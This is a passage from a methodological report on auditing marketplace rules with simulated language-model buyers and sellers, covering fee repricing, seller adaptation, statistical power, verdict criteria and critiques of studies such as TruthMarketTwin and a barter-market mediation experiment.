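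The sellers had trained against GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, so Tabacof and Joglekar tested them against two other buyers, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra. They also kept one kind of deal, used-car sales, out of training. Each seller went through 1,152 negotiations, covering 64 seeds, nine kinds of deal and both new buyers. The table shows how much each trained model improved on its untrained version at two learning rates. The learning rate controls how far each training step changes the model.

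| Parameters | All deals, standard rate | All deals, tripled rate | Cars only, standard rate | Cars only, tripled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 billion | +0.001 | +0.037 | +0.006 | +0.059 |
| 4.5 billion | +0.023 | +0.089 | -0.003 | +0.042 |
| 12 billion | +0.063 | +0.076 | +0.032 | +0.020 |
| 31 billion | +0.078 | +0.080 | +0.008 | +0.006 |

At the standard rate, the gain rises steadily with model size. It is statistically significant at 4.5 billion parameters but not at 2.3 billion, though the interval for the difference between the two gains, -0.002 to 0.046, includes zero. The clearest increase, from 4.5 to 12 billion, coincides with a change in architecture. Larger models also received more computation during training, and each model was trained only once at each rate. Tabacof and Joglekar therefore don't claim a general law relating size to improvement.

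Tripling the rate nearly quadrupled the 4.5-billion-parameter model's gain with about half as many training steps. Someone who had tried only the standard rate might have concluded that small models can hardly learn to negotiate.

The car results, from 128 negotiations per seller, are too imprecise to confirm the pattern. At the standard rate, their intervals extend about 0.03 on each side, as much as the largest gain at that rate. Under the research plan, the researchers were to double the number of car negotiations if the largest model's interval included zero. The interval did include zero, but they skipped the extension because of the cost, which they disclose in a log of departures from the plan.

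Testing with two buyers was more informative. Tabacof and Joglekar also trained the smallest model at ten times the standard rate, which raised its average score by 0.050. Its score rose by 0.112 against GPT-5.6-Terra, a relative of the buyers it had trained with, but showed no detectable change against Claude Sonnet 5 (-0.012). The study used only one buyer per family, so it can't show whether the family or the particular model made the difference. With only the GPT buyer, this model would have ranked as the best of the small sellers.

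Better sellers also didn't necessarily improve the market. For the two largest models at the standard rate, buyers lost about nine tenths of what sellers gained, and their combined score didn't change detectably.

Before any training, the plan set four checks: the deal rate had to hold up, unreadable messages had to stay rare, negotiations had to end before the time limit, and the researchers had to read sample transcripts from every trained seller. The small model trained at ten times the standard rate failed three of these. The 31-billion-parameter model trained at three times the standard rate passed all four but failed two checks that the researchers added after seeing results. It began 30.3% of its messages with the same three words, and it opened 78.1% of car negotiations as if it were the buyer. For the same model trained at the standard rate, these figures were 14.4% and 14.1%.

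Those late checks are harder to interpret. Both 12-billion-parameter models repeated their opening words even more often, and the researchers had recorded this as a feature of the training method rather than a failure. The standard-rate 12-billion-parameter model also opened as the buyer in 76.6% of car negotiations. Late checks can still reveal problems, as the comparison between buyers did, but an auditor who adds one should apply the same pass mark to every model and confirm any failure on new cases.

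## Letting sellers adapt to the rule

A hotel that earns less under a new rule has a reason to change its prices, and the new prices may cancel much of what guests gained. The hotel audit can't show whether this happens, because each seller makes a single offer and has no record of earlier guests or of the profit it made from them. An auditor can measure how much of a gain would last by comparing a market where sellers can respond to their results with an otherwise identical market where they can't.

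### How a banned fee comes back as a higher price

Gabaix and Laibson (2006), in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, use a hotel to explain the problem. A room costs the hotel $100 to supply. Guests who don't think ahead spend another $20 on extras such as parking and phone calls, which cost the hotel nothing. Competition pushes the advertised price down to $80, where the hotel breaks even. A guest who knows about the charges can avoid them through $10 worth of inconvenience, so the room effectively costs that guest $90.

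A rival that charges $100 and makes every extra free will struggle to win customers. Guests who ignore extras see only a higher price, and guests who learn about the extras do better by taking the $80 room and avoiding them. Competition may therefore leave such fees in place, which is an argument for a rule against them, although the fees also subsidize the $80 room.

Armstrong and Vickers (2012), in *Consumer Protection and Contingent Charges*, give a formula for the break-even price. Let C be the cost of the basic product, c the cost of the extra, and $\bar{p}$ the highest fee a seller can charge. A customer who doesn't plan ahead pays the fee α times on average, and a share σ of customers avoid it. If competition removes all profit, the price of the basic product is

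$$P = C - \alpha(1-\sigma)(\bar{p} - c).$$

The last term is the average profit from fees, which customers get back as a lower price. Suppose a quarter of the hotel's guests avoid the $20 fee, and doing so is again an inconvenience worth $10. The room then costs $100 - 0.75 × $20 = $85. The table shows what happens when a rule lowers the maximum fee and hotels reprice until they break even. The cost to guests who plan ahead includes their inconvenience.

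| Highest fee | Room price | Cost to guests who don't plan ahead | Cost to guests who do | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $85 | $105 | $95 | $102.50 |
| $16 | $88 | $104 | $98 | $102.50 |
| Fee banned | $100 | $100 | $100 | $100.00 |

In a test that banned the fee but kept the room at $85, the average guest would be $17.50 better off and the hotel would lose $15 per guest. Once the hotel raises its price to $100, the average guest's gain falls to $2.50, which is the inconvenience guests no longer face.

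If every guest still books at $100, total welfare rises by $2.50 whether the sellers are frozen or free to adapt, but freezing them exaggerates the guests' gain sevenfold. If the higher price stops some guests from booking, the test with frozen sellers overstates the gain in total welfare too.

Lowering the fee to $16 doesn't change the average cost, but only shifts money from guests who plan ahead to guests who don't. As Armstrong and Vickers show, a cap reduces the average cost only when it is low enough that sellers prefer to charge a fee nobody bothers to avoid. In this example, the cap must be below about $13.33, where hotels earn more by charging everyone $10.

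Sellers don't always recover the lost revenue. In *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues (2015) explain that sellers recover all of it if competition is perfect or if customers take every fee fully into account. Otherwise, a rule can lower what customers pay overall. Armstrong and Vickers add another case, where the basic product is free and its price can't fall below zero. Sellers then keep some of the profit from fees, so a cap can reduce that profit without raising the basic price.

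Agarwal and colleagues also studied a real rule, a 2009 US law that limited certain fees on consumer credit cards but not on small-business cards. They compared the two kinds of card before and after the law. For consumers with low credit scores, annual fees fell by an amount equal to 5.3% of the average balance. The best estimate is that banks recovered none of the lost fees through higher interest, though the data can't rule out a recovery of up to 61%. The study covers 160 million accounts, but the estimate is still imprecise because accounts at the same bank share that bank's pricing decisions, so the researchers based this calculation on 46 groups of accounts.

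Holding sellers' behavior fixed in a simulation means assuming that they would recover none of the money they lose under the rule. The credit card evidence suggests this is sometimes nearly true, but an auditor has to test it.

### Car rentals with frozen and adaptive sellers

In *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, Huang and Xiao (2026) ran such a test in a simulated car-rental market. They studied shopping assistants, but the same design would work for a guardrail.

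Language models play the renters, the assistants and six sellers, and a pricing tool advises the sellers. Each contract has a daily rate and two possible fees. One is a fuel fee, which the renter can avoid only by doing something in person. The other is for a pre-selected add-on, which an assistant can cancel online if it has permission to act. Half the renters receive an assistant, and in the main experiment the assistant has this permission.

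Huang and Xiao copied each market into four branches:

| | Frozen sellers | Adaptive sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has an assistant | A | B |
| Half the renters have one | C | D |

The difference between C and A is the effect of the assistants before sellers respond, and the difference between D and B is the effect after they respond. Comparing D with A would be a mistake, because adaptive sellers may change their prices over time even if nobody has an assistant. The branches also use the same random draws.

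Huang and Xiao measured the remaining noise by running three pairs of twin markets in which nothing changed, so any difference between twins came from chance.

Forecasts made before the main experiment came from a simpler market whose participants followed programmed rules based on evidence about human behaviour. The table compares these forecasts with the results from 30 markets, in dollars per renter-day. The later figures come from the last 8 of 24 periods, and the ranges are 95% intervals.

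| | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Saving for renters with assistants, first day | 13.8 ± 0.4 | 13.3 ± 1.5 |
| Saving for renters with assistants, after adaptation | 5.6 ± 0.3 | 8.7 ± 1.4 |
| Rise in the daily rate | 9.6 ± 0.3 | 4.4 ± 1.8 |
| Extra cost to renters without assistants | 3.60 ± 0.34 | 0.38 ± 0.94 |

Renters with assistants saved $13.7 per day when sellers' behavior was held fixed and $8.7 when sellers could adapt, so adaptation reduced the savings by about a third.

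Sellers recovered part of the lost fee revenue by charging a higher daily rate, as in the hotel example. For each dollar of fees they lost, sellers gained $1.20 from higher rates but gave up another 65 cents by cutting fees, for a net recovery of 55 cents. The net estimate is imprecise, with an interval from 24 to 86 cents. Huang and Xiao compare this to the US credit card law, where they say fees partly moved into rates. But Agarwal and colleagues' best estimate is that none of the lost fees moved into rates.

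Of the remaining saving of $8.7, $5.01 came from lower bills for renters with assistants. The other $3.71 came from more of them ending the day with a car, because the simulated renters often failed to complete a booking and then had to pay for a taxi.

These figures measure spending, not total welfare. A lower bill mostly moves money from the seller to the renter. A completed rental creates value if supplying the car costs less than the taxi would have, but the $3.71 depends on the taxi price that Huang and Xiao chose. Researchers who use this design to study guardrails should also record the sellers' costs so they can calculate welfare in every branch.

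The simulated renters also read far more of the fine print than people do. Huang and Xiao had planned a check for this before the experiment, and when the model failed it, they continued under a fallback plan they had prepared in advance. Renters who read the terms avoid some fees without help, so sellers have less fee revenue to lose. With less attentive renters, the results might be closer to the forecast, with a larger rise in the daily rate and a higher cost to people without assistants.

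### Customers the change was not meant to help

When sellers reprice, customers who got nothing from the change may pay more. Huang and Xiao forecast that renters without assistants would pay $3.60 more per day. They measured an increase of $0.38 (interval about -$0.6 to $1.3), which was smaller than the typical difference between twin markets.

The first ten markets gave a different impression:

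| Markets | Extra cost to renters without assistants |
|---|---|
| First ten | 1.71 ± 1.61 |
| Next twenty | -0.28 ± 1.14 |
| All thirty | 0.38 ± 0.94 |

Based on the first ten alone, we would conclude that these renters paid more, because the interval just excludes zero. The two batches differ by about $2, which is somewhat more than chance would usually explain (a rough test using the published intervals gives a p-value of about 0.04). Both suggest a smaller cost than the forecast. The pooled result is compatible with no cost or a cost of up to $1.3 per day.

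The paper is also inconsistent about whether the twenty-market replication had finished. Its discussion of limitations describes the replication as still running at submission, but its abstract and results include all thirty markets. This is the first version, dated October 5, 2026, so anyone who relies on the pooled figures should look for a later one that explains which markets had finished.

Some customers can lose from a rule even when the market as a whole improves. In the hotel example, banning the fee saves the average guest $2.50 but costs each guest who plans ahead $5. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026), a theoretical study, finds a similar pattern with shopping agents. If both prices on the agent's platform fall, all consumers do at least as well as before. If prices rise, consumers can gain on average while some who switch products lose. An auditor should therefore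 choose before the experiment which groups to report, such as guests who already avoided extras and guests who didn't.

### Why agents in one market aren't independent

As in the price war described earlier, the unit to count is the whole market, because a rate rise by one of the six sellers can affect every renter. How much counting renters instead would overstate the evidence depends on how similar outcomes are within a market. Suppose there are N markets with m renters each, and the outcomes of two renters in the same market have correlation ρ. For estimating an average, they provide as much information as

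$$\frac{Nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent renters. With 30 markets, 100 renters in each and a correlation of 0.2, the 3,000 renters are worth only about 144 independent ones. Even with a million renters per market, the figure would never exceed 150. Doubling the number of markets would double it.

The spread of results across Huang and Xiao's thirty markets implies a standard deviation of about $2.50 for the daily cost to renters without assistants. With that much variation, a study of ten markets would usually detect a cost of about $2.50 per day, and a study of thirty would usually detect a cost of about $1.30.

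Customers in the same market also can't serve as a reliable control group. If the forecast had been right, renters with assistants would have saved $5.6 and those without would have paid $3.6 more. Comparing the two groups would have shown a difference of $9.2, which overstates the saving by almost two thirds and hides the cost to renters without assistants. A platform that tries a guardrail on half its guests faces the same risk, because sellers may raise the prices they charge everyone. Comparing whole markets with and without the rule avoids this problem.

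### Different sellers respond differently

Thirty markets had used the same seller model, so Huang and Xiao tested whether another model would respond differently. They replaced only the sellers' model and kept the same renters, assistants and seeds. The original sellers had defended their fees, but the new ones mostly followed the pricing tool. They charged no fees in 87% of seller-periods (a seller-period is one seller in one period) and kept their daily rates flat when assistants arrived.

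Across seven versions of the market, renters without assistants tended to fare worse when sellers had more fee revenue at stake. At one extreme, where programmed renters who never read the terms faced AI sellers with $14.6 of fees at stake per renter-day, renters without assistants paid $5.6 more once other renters had them. At the other extreme, where a second model family played every role, they saved $4.7 (interval ± 2.0). The intervals for several versions in between included zero.

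Fee revenue alone didn't determine the cost to renters without assistants. That cost was $3.6 in the programmed market used for the forecasts and $0.4 in the main AI market, though both markets had $12.7 at stake. Huang and Xiao treat the overall pattern as descriptive, but it suggests that a guardrail study could usefully measure how much sellers earn from the forbidden behaviour before the rule begins, since sellers who earn almost nothing from it have little to recover.

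### Taking fee-setting away from the sellers

Huang and Xiao also tested a change closer to a guardrail. In six of their markets, they let the pricing tool set fees and told the sellers that its fee schedule would apply. The sellers still chose how to present their offers and could adjust their daily rates within limits.

The share of seller-periods with no fees rose from 0.19 to 0.89 when some renters had assistants. The next table shows what the renters chosen to receive assistants paid per day over the whole run, in the branches where they received them and in the branches where nobody did.

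| | Sellers set fees | Tool sets fees | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost without assistants | 101.3 | 99.8 | -1.5 |
| Cost with assistants | 90.9 | 94.7 | +3.8 |
| Saving from having an assistant | 10.4 | 5.1 | -5.3 |

An assistant has less to do in a market without fees, so a smaller saving from assistants doesn't by itself mean that the rule harmed renters. The first two rows are more informative. On average, the rule cut costs by $1.5 when nobody had an assistant, and raised them by $3.8 for the same renters when they had one. Its apparent effect therefore depended on which tools buyers already had, and an auditor who tested it only without assistants would have missed the increase.

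These results come from only six markets. The saving fell in all six, and the change over the whole run was -5.3 ± 4.2. But Huang and Xiao had chosen in advance to base their main comparison on the last eight periods. There the saving fell from 7.5 to 4.7, and the interval for the change, -2.8 ± 5.0, includes zero. The evidence that the saving shrank is therefore weaker than it appears from the whole run. Renters without assistants seemed to do better when the tool set fees, but the interval for that difference also includes zero.

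Announcing the change was part of the treatment. Once sellers knew that the tool's schedule would apply, they proposed the same schedule themselves in 99% of seller-periods. The announcement suits a test of a marketplace rule, since a platform would normally publish its rules. But the test doesn't show what would happen if the platform changed the fees without telling sellers.

Sellers can also respond in ways unrelated to price. Huang and Xiao found that when customers had to cancel add-ons by telephone, assistants lost nearly all their value. An experiment that lets sellers change only their prices would miss this. Under the hotel audit's conduct rule, sellers might describe breakfast as an essential part of the room. Under the information rule, they might ask why a guest is travelling and guess the urgency from the answer. The auditor should give adaptive sellers these options and record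 which ones they use.

### Calculating the response instead

An auditor can calculate what profitable sellers would do instead of waiting for AI sellers to adapt. Ning did this with the subscription buyers described earlier. Each of two sellers could choose from three price markups and three ways of describing its fees, and Ning tested the buyer agents on all 81 combinations.

When every combination counted equally, the buyer that wrote out its arithmetic for a calculator earned 31.43, and the one that received verified totals earned 26.47. The order reversed once Ning let sellers pursue their own profit. In the worst case, the calculator buyer then earned 32.92 and the buyer with verified totals earned 53.06.

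The calculator buyer made better choices from a fixed set of offers, but it gave sellers less reason to lower their prices than the buyer with verified totals did. In one comparison, Ning fixed the rival's offer and cut a seller's monthly markup from 4 to zero. The cut reduced the seller's profit from 28.23 to 20.40 with calculator buyers, but raised it from 31.87 to 34.20 with buyers that had verified totals.

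Keeping the sellers' choices fixed also made this result look more certain. Ning worked out those choices on 32 scenarios and reused them in 16 new ones. Verified totals then gave buyers an advantage of 25.51, with an interval of 10.69 to 42.08. But in the new scenarios, sellers could have earned more by changing their choices, especially when they faced the calculator buyer. Solving for the choices again in each sample gave the wider interval already mentioned, which includes zero.

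A calculation like this covers only the options the researcher provides, and it assumes that sellers find the profitable ones. AI sellers may discover tactics that nobody listed, but they may also fail to make an obvious price increase within 24 periods. An auditor can combine the two methods by adding a scripted seller that searches for the most profitable offer under the rule. If the script raises its prices and the AI sellers don't, the AI sellers may have missed the opportunity, and merchants with better agents could still take back the gain.

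## Reaching a verdict, with three studies judged

A simulation can show a large gain in welfare without showing that a marketplace rule caused it. Zhu and Chang set four conditions that a study must meet before anyone presents its result as the effect of a rule:

- Incentives: the seller responds measurably to its stated goal.
- Protocol isolation: every arm has the same offer schema, decision code, parser and number of rounds, so only the rule differs.
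- Stability: the effect, averaged over guests, stands out from the noise between repeated conversations.
- Complete accounting: the study reports completion, buyer surplus, seller profit and welfare together, and doesn't call a transfer a gain in welfare.

A result is "invalid" if a known design fault means the comparison can't support the study's claim. It is "inconclusive" if the question makes sense but the evidence is too sparse or noisy to answer it. Only a study that meets all four conditions can support the conclusion that a rule helps, harms or makes no practical difference.

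A claim about profit-seeking sellers is invalid if a good test of their incentives shows that they ignore their goal, and inconclusive if the test is too small to tell whether they do.

### Why neither verdict means "no effect"

An invalid result leaves the rule's effect unknown. The first hotel experiment gave +87.4 for the smallest model, and discarding that figure does not show that the effect is zero.

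An inconclusive result may be compatible with a large benefit. In the corrected experiment, the interval for the rules' effect on welfare with the largest model runs from -1.5 to 56.6, and average welfare without the rules was 105.4. A platform that read this as "no effect" might reject a pair of rules that raises welfare by about half.

To show that a rule makes no practical difference, a study needs an interval that lies entirely within a range too small to matter. Suppose a platform doesn't care about changes of less than 5 units per guest. The corrected experiment implies a standard deviation of about 81 per guest, so even if the estimate came out at exactly zero, the study would need

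$$N > \left(\frac{1.96 \times 81}{5}\right)^2 \approx 1{,}008 \text{ guests.}$$

Zhu and Chang had 30.

### The hotel audit's verdict on itself

The original hotel result is invalid because it fails protocol isolation. The corrected rerun passes on isolation and accounting, but the test of the seller's prompt didn't show whether the seller pursues profit. The repeated conversations were also too few and too noisy to determine the size of the effect. Zhu and Chang therefore judge the rerun inconclusive about whether the rules work.

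This verdict applies only to the claim about the rules. The audit also showed that the gains depended heavily on the offer schema and chooser, and that the rules raised welfare with one scripted seller and lowered it with the other.

The evidence behind the verdict is also narrow. It comes from invented guests and one family of small models, and the conversations were repeated for only four guests, who were picked for their large gains. A larger study with newer models might meet the conditions easily.

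A study could meet all four conditions with one model, one product and sellers that never change their prices, so meeting them would not show that a rule works on a real platform. Zhu and Chang call their conditions a minimum, and warn that audit language can give false assurance if it leaves out privacy, fairness or harms that appear only in real use. A favourable verdict should therefore name the models and the market it covers.

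### Are the conditions too strict?

Platforms have to make decisions even when the evidence is weak, so a standard that rejects most studies could leave them guessing. *Proxy-Validated LLM UX Micro-Simulations* (2026) takes a looser approach to simulated users of a product. It presents simulations as support for early decisions, and its imperfect measure as useful for comparing versions where its bias is consistent.

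The first hotel experiment would have failed that standard too, because its software favoured one arm. The looser approach matters more for studies like the corrected rerun, which has comparable arms but a noisy result.

Another option is to grade the claim instead of passing or failing the study. In *ODD+LLM*, a proposed standard for documenting simulations, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) label studies as exploratory, as claiming to explain a mechanism, or as drawing conclusions for policy. The corrected hotel experiment would be a respectable exploratory study. Zhu and Chang already accept a study that fails their conditions as a description of what its models did, so the two approaches are more similar than they seem.

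Labels won't help if authors make policy claims anyway. Downes and colleagues scored published simulations from 0 to 2 on how fully they specified their main call to a model. The nine that drew policy conclusions averaged 0.72, compared with 1.00 for the 11 that claimed to explain a mechanism. The samples are small and the policy studies tended to be more complex, but the studies with the strongest claims were not the best documented.

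The verdict limits only what a study may claim. If a rule is easy to try and withdraw, a platform can still have good reason to run a short live trial after an inconclusive but promising result.

The objection about thresholds is harder to answer. Zhu and Chang don't give a number for how strongly a seller must respond to its goal, or how precise an estimate must be. In their earlier study of pricing agents, *When Outcome Looks Right But Discipline Fails* (2026), they call such thresholds "domain choices". Two careful auditors can therefore disagree. If the interval for a rule's effect is 5 to 40, an auditor who requires only some gain would accept the rule, while one who needs a gain of 20 to cover its running costs would call the result inconclusive. Both are reasonable, provided they chose their thresholds before seeing the interval. Publishing the interval lets others apply their own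 thresholds.

### Staked warranties in TruthMarketTwin

Lei and colleagues tested the staked warranties described earlier in a simulated market called TruthMarketTwin. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, played ten sellers and ten buyers over ten rounds. They ran the simulation five times with only reputation scores and five times with warranties as well.

The platform fixes the price of each advertised quality, so there are three main kinds of sale:

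| Sale | Cost | Price | Worth to buyer | Seller profit | Buyer utility | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, high quality | 4 | 8 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Honest, low quality | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Low quality sold as high | 2 | 8 | 4 | 6 | -4 | 2 |

These are the average results per run:

| | Reputation only | With warranties |
|---|---|---|
| Honest high-quality sales | 216.0 | 364.6 |
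| Honest low-quality sales | 95.2 | 83.0 |
| Deceptive sales | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Seller profit | 1234.0 | 1625.4 |
| Buyer utility | 776.0 | 1485.4 |
| Welfare | 2010.0 | 3110.8 |

Chance is an unlikely explanation for these gains. Seller profit had a standard deviation of 46.7 across the five runs without warranties and 37.6 across the five with them, so the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{46.7^2}{5}+\frac{37.6^2}{5}} \approx 26.8.$$

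With so few runs, a 95% interval extends about 2.33 standard errors on each side of the estimate. That gives 329 to 454 for the profit gain of 391.4, and 393 to 1,026 for the buyer utility gain of 709.4. Lei and colleagues don't report the spread of the total, but it can't exceed the sum of the two spreads they do report. If we cautiously assume it equals that sum, the welfare gain of 1,100.8 has an interval of about 730 to 1,470.

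The number of sales rose from 357.0 to 461.6, and average welfare per sale rose from 5.63 to 6.74. If we value the extra sales at the old average, 589 of the gain in total welfare came from more sales and 512 from better ones. If we value them at the new average, the figures are 705 and 396. So the extra sales account for 53% to 64% of the gain.

However, buyers in both arms had so much money that they bought every unit on offer, including the fakes. Neither bad ratings nor warranties affected whether a unit sold, so the warranties can only have increased sales by changing what sellers chose to make, not by persuading hesitant buyers.

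It isn't clear why profit-seeking sellers would have made that change. Each seller can spend 18 per round, which pays for nine low-quality units or four high-quality ones. Selling the nine low-quality units as high-quality would earn 54, while selling the four high-quality units honestly would earn 16. Warranties are voluntary, so a seller could cheat without offering one and still earn 54. In the study, sellers averaged 12.3 per round without warranties and 16.3 with them.

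Lei and colleagues point out that a rational seller in this market would not offer a warranty on its fakes. But the prompt told sellers that buyers might not be able to afford everything and that a higher rating might attract more buyers, so honesty may have looked profitable. The improvement might disappear once sellers learned that everything sells.

The study also gives no direct evidence that the penalty had any effect. The reported profit and utility totals exactly equal the number of sales of each kind multiplied by the amounts in the first table. If the totals include penalties, no seller forfeited a deposit and no buyer paid to challenge a claim. The results tables do not show how many listings carried a warranty.

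The fixed prices determine part of the result. Each time a seller replaces a low-quality unit with an honest high-quality one, welfare rises by 6, and the price splits the gain from an honest sale equally between buyer and seller. Sellers can't charge more for goods with a warranty. In a real market they might, and some of the buyers' 709.4 could then go to sellers. Honest sellers also get their deposits back in full, and the reported profits don't subtract any cost for tying up that money.

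#### When sellers could talk to each other

Lei and colleagues also ran versions in which sellers could exchange messages, and began each run with a warning about higher platform fees, a price war or a large loan payment due in a week. They expected this pressure to encourage cheating, but without warranties there were only 7.4 to 9.8 deceptive sales per run, compared with 45.8 in the main test.

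| Version | Welfare, reputation only | Welfare, with warranties | Gain | Cautious 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 2010.0 | 3110.8 | 1100.8 | 730 to 1,470 |
| Platform fees | 2938.8 | 3168.8 | 230.0 | 70 to 390 |
| Price war | 2799.6 | 2979.6 | 180.0 | -30 to 390 |
| Loan payment due | 2990.4 | 3140.4 | 150.0 | -40 to 340 |

In the other versions, the gain from warranties was only 14% to 21% as large as in the main test, almost entirely because the reputation-only market did better. Ten sellers with these budgets could produce at most 3,400 in ten rounds, with each making four high-quality units and one low-quality unit per round. The reputation-only market reached 59% of that maximum in the main test and 82% to 88% in the other versions, which left much less room for warranties to improve the result.

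The study introduced messaging and the warnings together, so it can't separate their effects. The paper also contradicts itself about the main test, which had no messaging according to one passage and active messaging according to another. In a separate test of sellers' intentions, the reputation-only market had 131.6 fake listings per run. Every listing sold, so this should match the 45.8 in the main test. The gap is about 3.8 standard errors, which suggests the two tests differed in some way the paper doesn't explain.

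The accounting is good, since the study reports results for both sides and every sale. The main gain is stable across its five runs, but its size varies across versions of the market. Nobody has checked whether the sellers pursue profit, and the contradiction about messaging leaves protocol isolation in doubt. The result is inconclusive as evidence for a platform's policy. It does support the narrower claim that average welfare was higher with warranties in all four versions, given GPT-4o sellers, these prompts and fixed prices.

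Lei and colleagues call their results "directional evidence", which seems right. *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI* (Mehta, Nichols and colleagues, 2025) also found that staked claims limited deceptive selling, in an experiment with 250 human participants as buyers and language models as sellers. This second result makes the direction of the effect more believable, though the two studies aren't fully independent because Swapneel Mehta is an author of both.

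### Mediation in a barter market

Ng and Shen compared eight ways of organising their barter market, in which 18 agents running on the model DeepSeek-V3 trade three kinds of goods for 200 rounds. After round 50 they began adding programs that always cheat, and by the end there were 16 of them. They scored each way of organising the market by adding up the honest agents' average utility from each round.

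| Arrangement | First 50 rounds | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 359 | 1556 |
| Agents can drop and add trading partners | 339 | 1352 |
| Automatic fines and suspensions | 318 | 1288 |
| Messages only (the baseline) | 318 | 1209 |
| Binding contracts | 271 | 1130 |
| Reputation scores | 283 | 1105 |
| Complaints to a judge | 206 | 852 |
| Sanctions that agents pay for | 189 | 685 |

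Mediation's score was 347, or 29%, higher than the baseline's. But Ng and Shen ran each arrangement only once, so there is no direct measure of how much the score varies between runs of the same arrangement. The 200 rounds don't provide one, because they all happen in one market with one randomly drawn trade network.

Another part of the study gives a rough idea of the noise. Ng and Shen replaced the simple cheats with language-model agents told to do harm, and tested six versions of the agents' instructions against mediation. The first version was meant to lower honest agents' utility, but that utility rose 14%, from 1556 to 1773. Ng and Shen suggest that the harmful agents accidentally helped by giving others more chances to trade. Chance could also explain the rise, and one run isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

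Including the original, there are seven runs with mediation, and their scores have a standard deviation of 129. If all of that variation were noise, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 182. The lead of 347 over the baseline is 1.9 times that, slightly below the usual threshold for significance, and the lead of 204 over the second-placed arrangement is 1.1 times that.

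Mediation was also the best of eight arrangements, so luck may have inflated its score (the winner's curse). If all eight were equally good, this much noise would put the top score about 184 above the average. Mediation's was 409 above, so luck probably doesn't explain the whole lead. But the noise estimate is crude, because some of the variation among the seven runs may come from real differences between the attacks.

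Protocol isolation is also a problem. The prompt in the mediation arm describes delegation as an agent's "strongest tool against defection" and advises using it with partners who have cheated before. The baseline prompt has no comparable advice. Mediation was already 41 points ahead in the first 50 rounds, before any programmed cheats arrived. The mediator may have prevented cheating among the ordinary agents, the advice may have made them more careful, or the lead may have been due to chance. A fair baseline prompt would include a warning of similar length about partners with a bad record.

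The explanation for mediation's success is also incomplete. Ng and Shen write that the volume of trade correlates with utility, but the baseline had 12,563 trades and mediation only 8,330. Mediation must have made up for the lower volume by improving the average trade or reducing wasted production.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful check, with six models, four simple games and three repeats of every match-up. It scales the results so that 0 means everyone betrays the others and 1 means everyone cooperates. The average was 0.072 with no added arrangement, 0.695 with mediation and 0.801 with contracts. Mediation's benefit therefore isn't limited to DeepSeek-V3 or to one lucky run, but it does depend on the model. GPT-4o scored only 0.243 with mediation, while the two versions of Gemini 3 Flash scored above 0.85.

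Contracts ranked first in those games but below the baseline in the barter market. Ng and Shen attribute the barter result to the work of proposing, reviewing and signing each contract, and to agents breaking 21.3% of the contracts due for delivery. It is therefore risky to assume that a ranking from one market will hold in another.

Ng and Shen's result is inconclusive on stability and incentives, and any benefit it shows can be attributed only to the mediator and the advice together. The study is a good reason to test mediation again with many runs. It can't support the ranking of the middle arrangements, or the claim that the most damaging attack lowers utility by 13.3%, because a change of about the same size went in the wrong direction.

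### Why outcomes can't show how a seller set its price

Suppose a hotel sells a guest a room with late checkout for 185. One seller might ask for the guest's limit and charge exactly that, while another might charge every guest 185 without asking. The price, profit and welfare are the same in both cases, so you can't distinguish the two sellers using any statistic calculated from them. Yet the information rule could matter a great deal for the first seller and not at all for the second.

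Zhu and Chang make this point in general terms. If two conversations differ in some respect but leave the same record, no measure computed from that record can recover the difference, so the only remedy is to keep more of the conversation.

In an advertising example from their earlier study of pricing agents, a simulated expert bids for advertising space and can see how much of its budget is left. Other agents try to imitate it without seeing the budget. One always makes the expert's most likely bid, and another picks bids at random, making each bid about as often as the expert does.

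| Bidder | Value earned per step | Share of bids at the middle price |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.482 | 42.6% |
| Always the likeliest bid | 0.475 | 60.3% |
| Bids in the expert's proportions | 0.467 | 43.2% |

One agent earned almost as much as the expert but bid quite differently. Another, which bid most like the expert, earned slightly less, so judging them by earnings alone would favour the worse imitation. The study's hotel example is less convincing on this point because revenue alone was enough to tell the agents apart. Those trained only on revenue earned about 94 per available room, compared with 108 for those trained on a rival's pricing.

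A transcript can show that the seller learned the guest's budget, but not that the seller used it. An auditor with the full text can test this by changing the budget in a copy of the conversation and asking the model for several new offers. If the offered price changes with the budget, the seller is using it. Even this evidence doesn't prove intent or legal liability, as Zhu and Chang note of their own methods.

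### What to keep and publish

Researchers should save enough for someone else to rerun the market and recalculate every result:

- The complete text that each model received before every call, and its raw reply.
- The model name requested and the name the provider reported, with the date, temperature and number format.
- The code for the offer schema, parser, retries, repairs and chooser, with a count of failures and repairs in each arm.
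- Each guest's assigned values, the seller's costs, every offer and every accepted deal.
- The seeds, the number of runs and the reason for leaving any run out.

*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) recommends recording both model names because a provider may change the model behind a name. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) adds that studies should state what others won't be able to reproduce, such as results from a model the provider has withdrawn. Chupilkin argues that studies should also report and vary the rules of interaction, since the result depends on those rules as well as the agents.

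Few studies do all this. Downes and colleagues reviewed 28 simulations with language-model agents and found that none fully specified its main call to the model. In 93% of cases where this applied, the paper didn't report how often the software failed to read the model's answer. One person did all the scoring, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

Downes and colleagues also showed that leaving out one instruction can change the results a lot. They rebuilt a published game in which 24 agents earn points by choosing the same letter as a partner. In the original paper, the model is told to answer as an outside observer predicting what a player will do. With that instruction, 35% of runs settled on the letter that agents individually favoured. When the model answered as the player instead, all 20 runs settled on that letter, and they did so three times faster. Six other changes, to details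 such as the order of the game history, had no detectable effect. Researchers can't easily tell in advance which details matter, so publishing the exact prompts is safer than describing them.

Full transcripts can expose what real customers want and can afford. Using invented guests avoids this problem, but a platform that uses real conversations should restrict access to the transcripts.

### A checklist in order of cost

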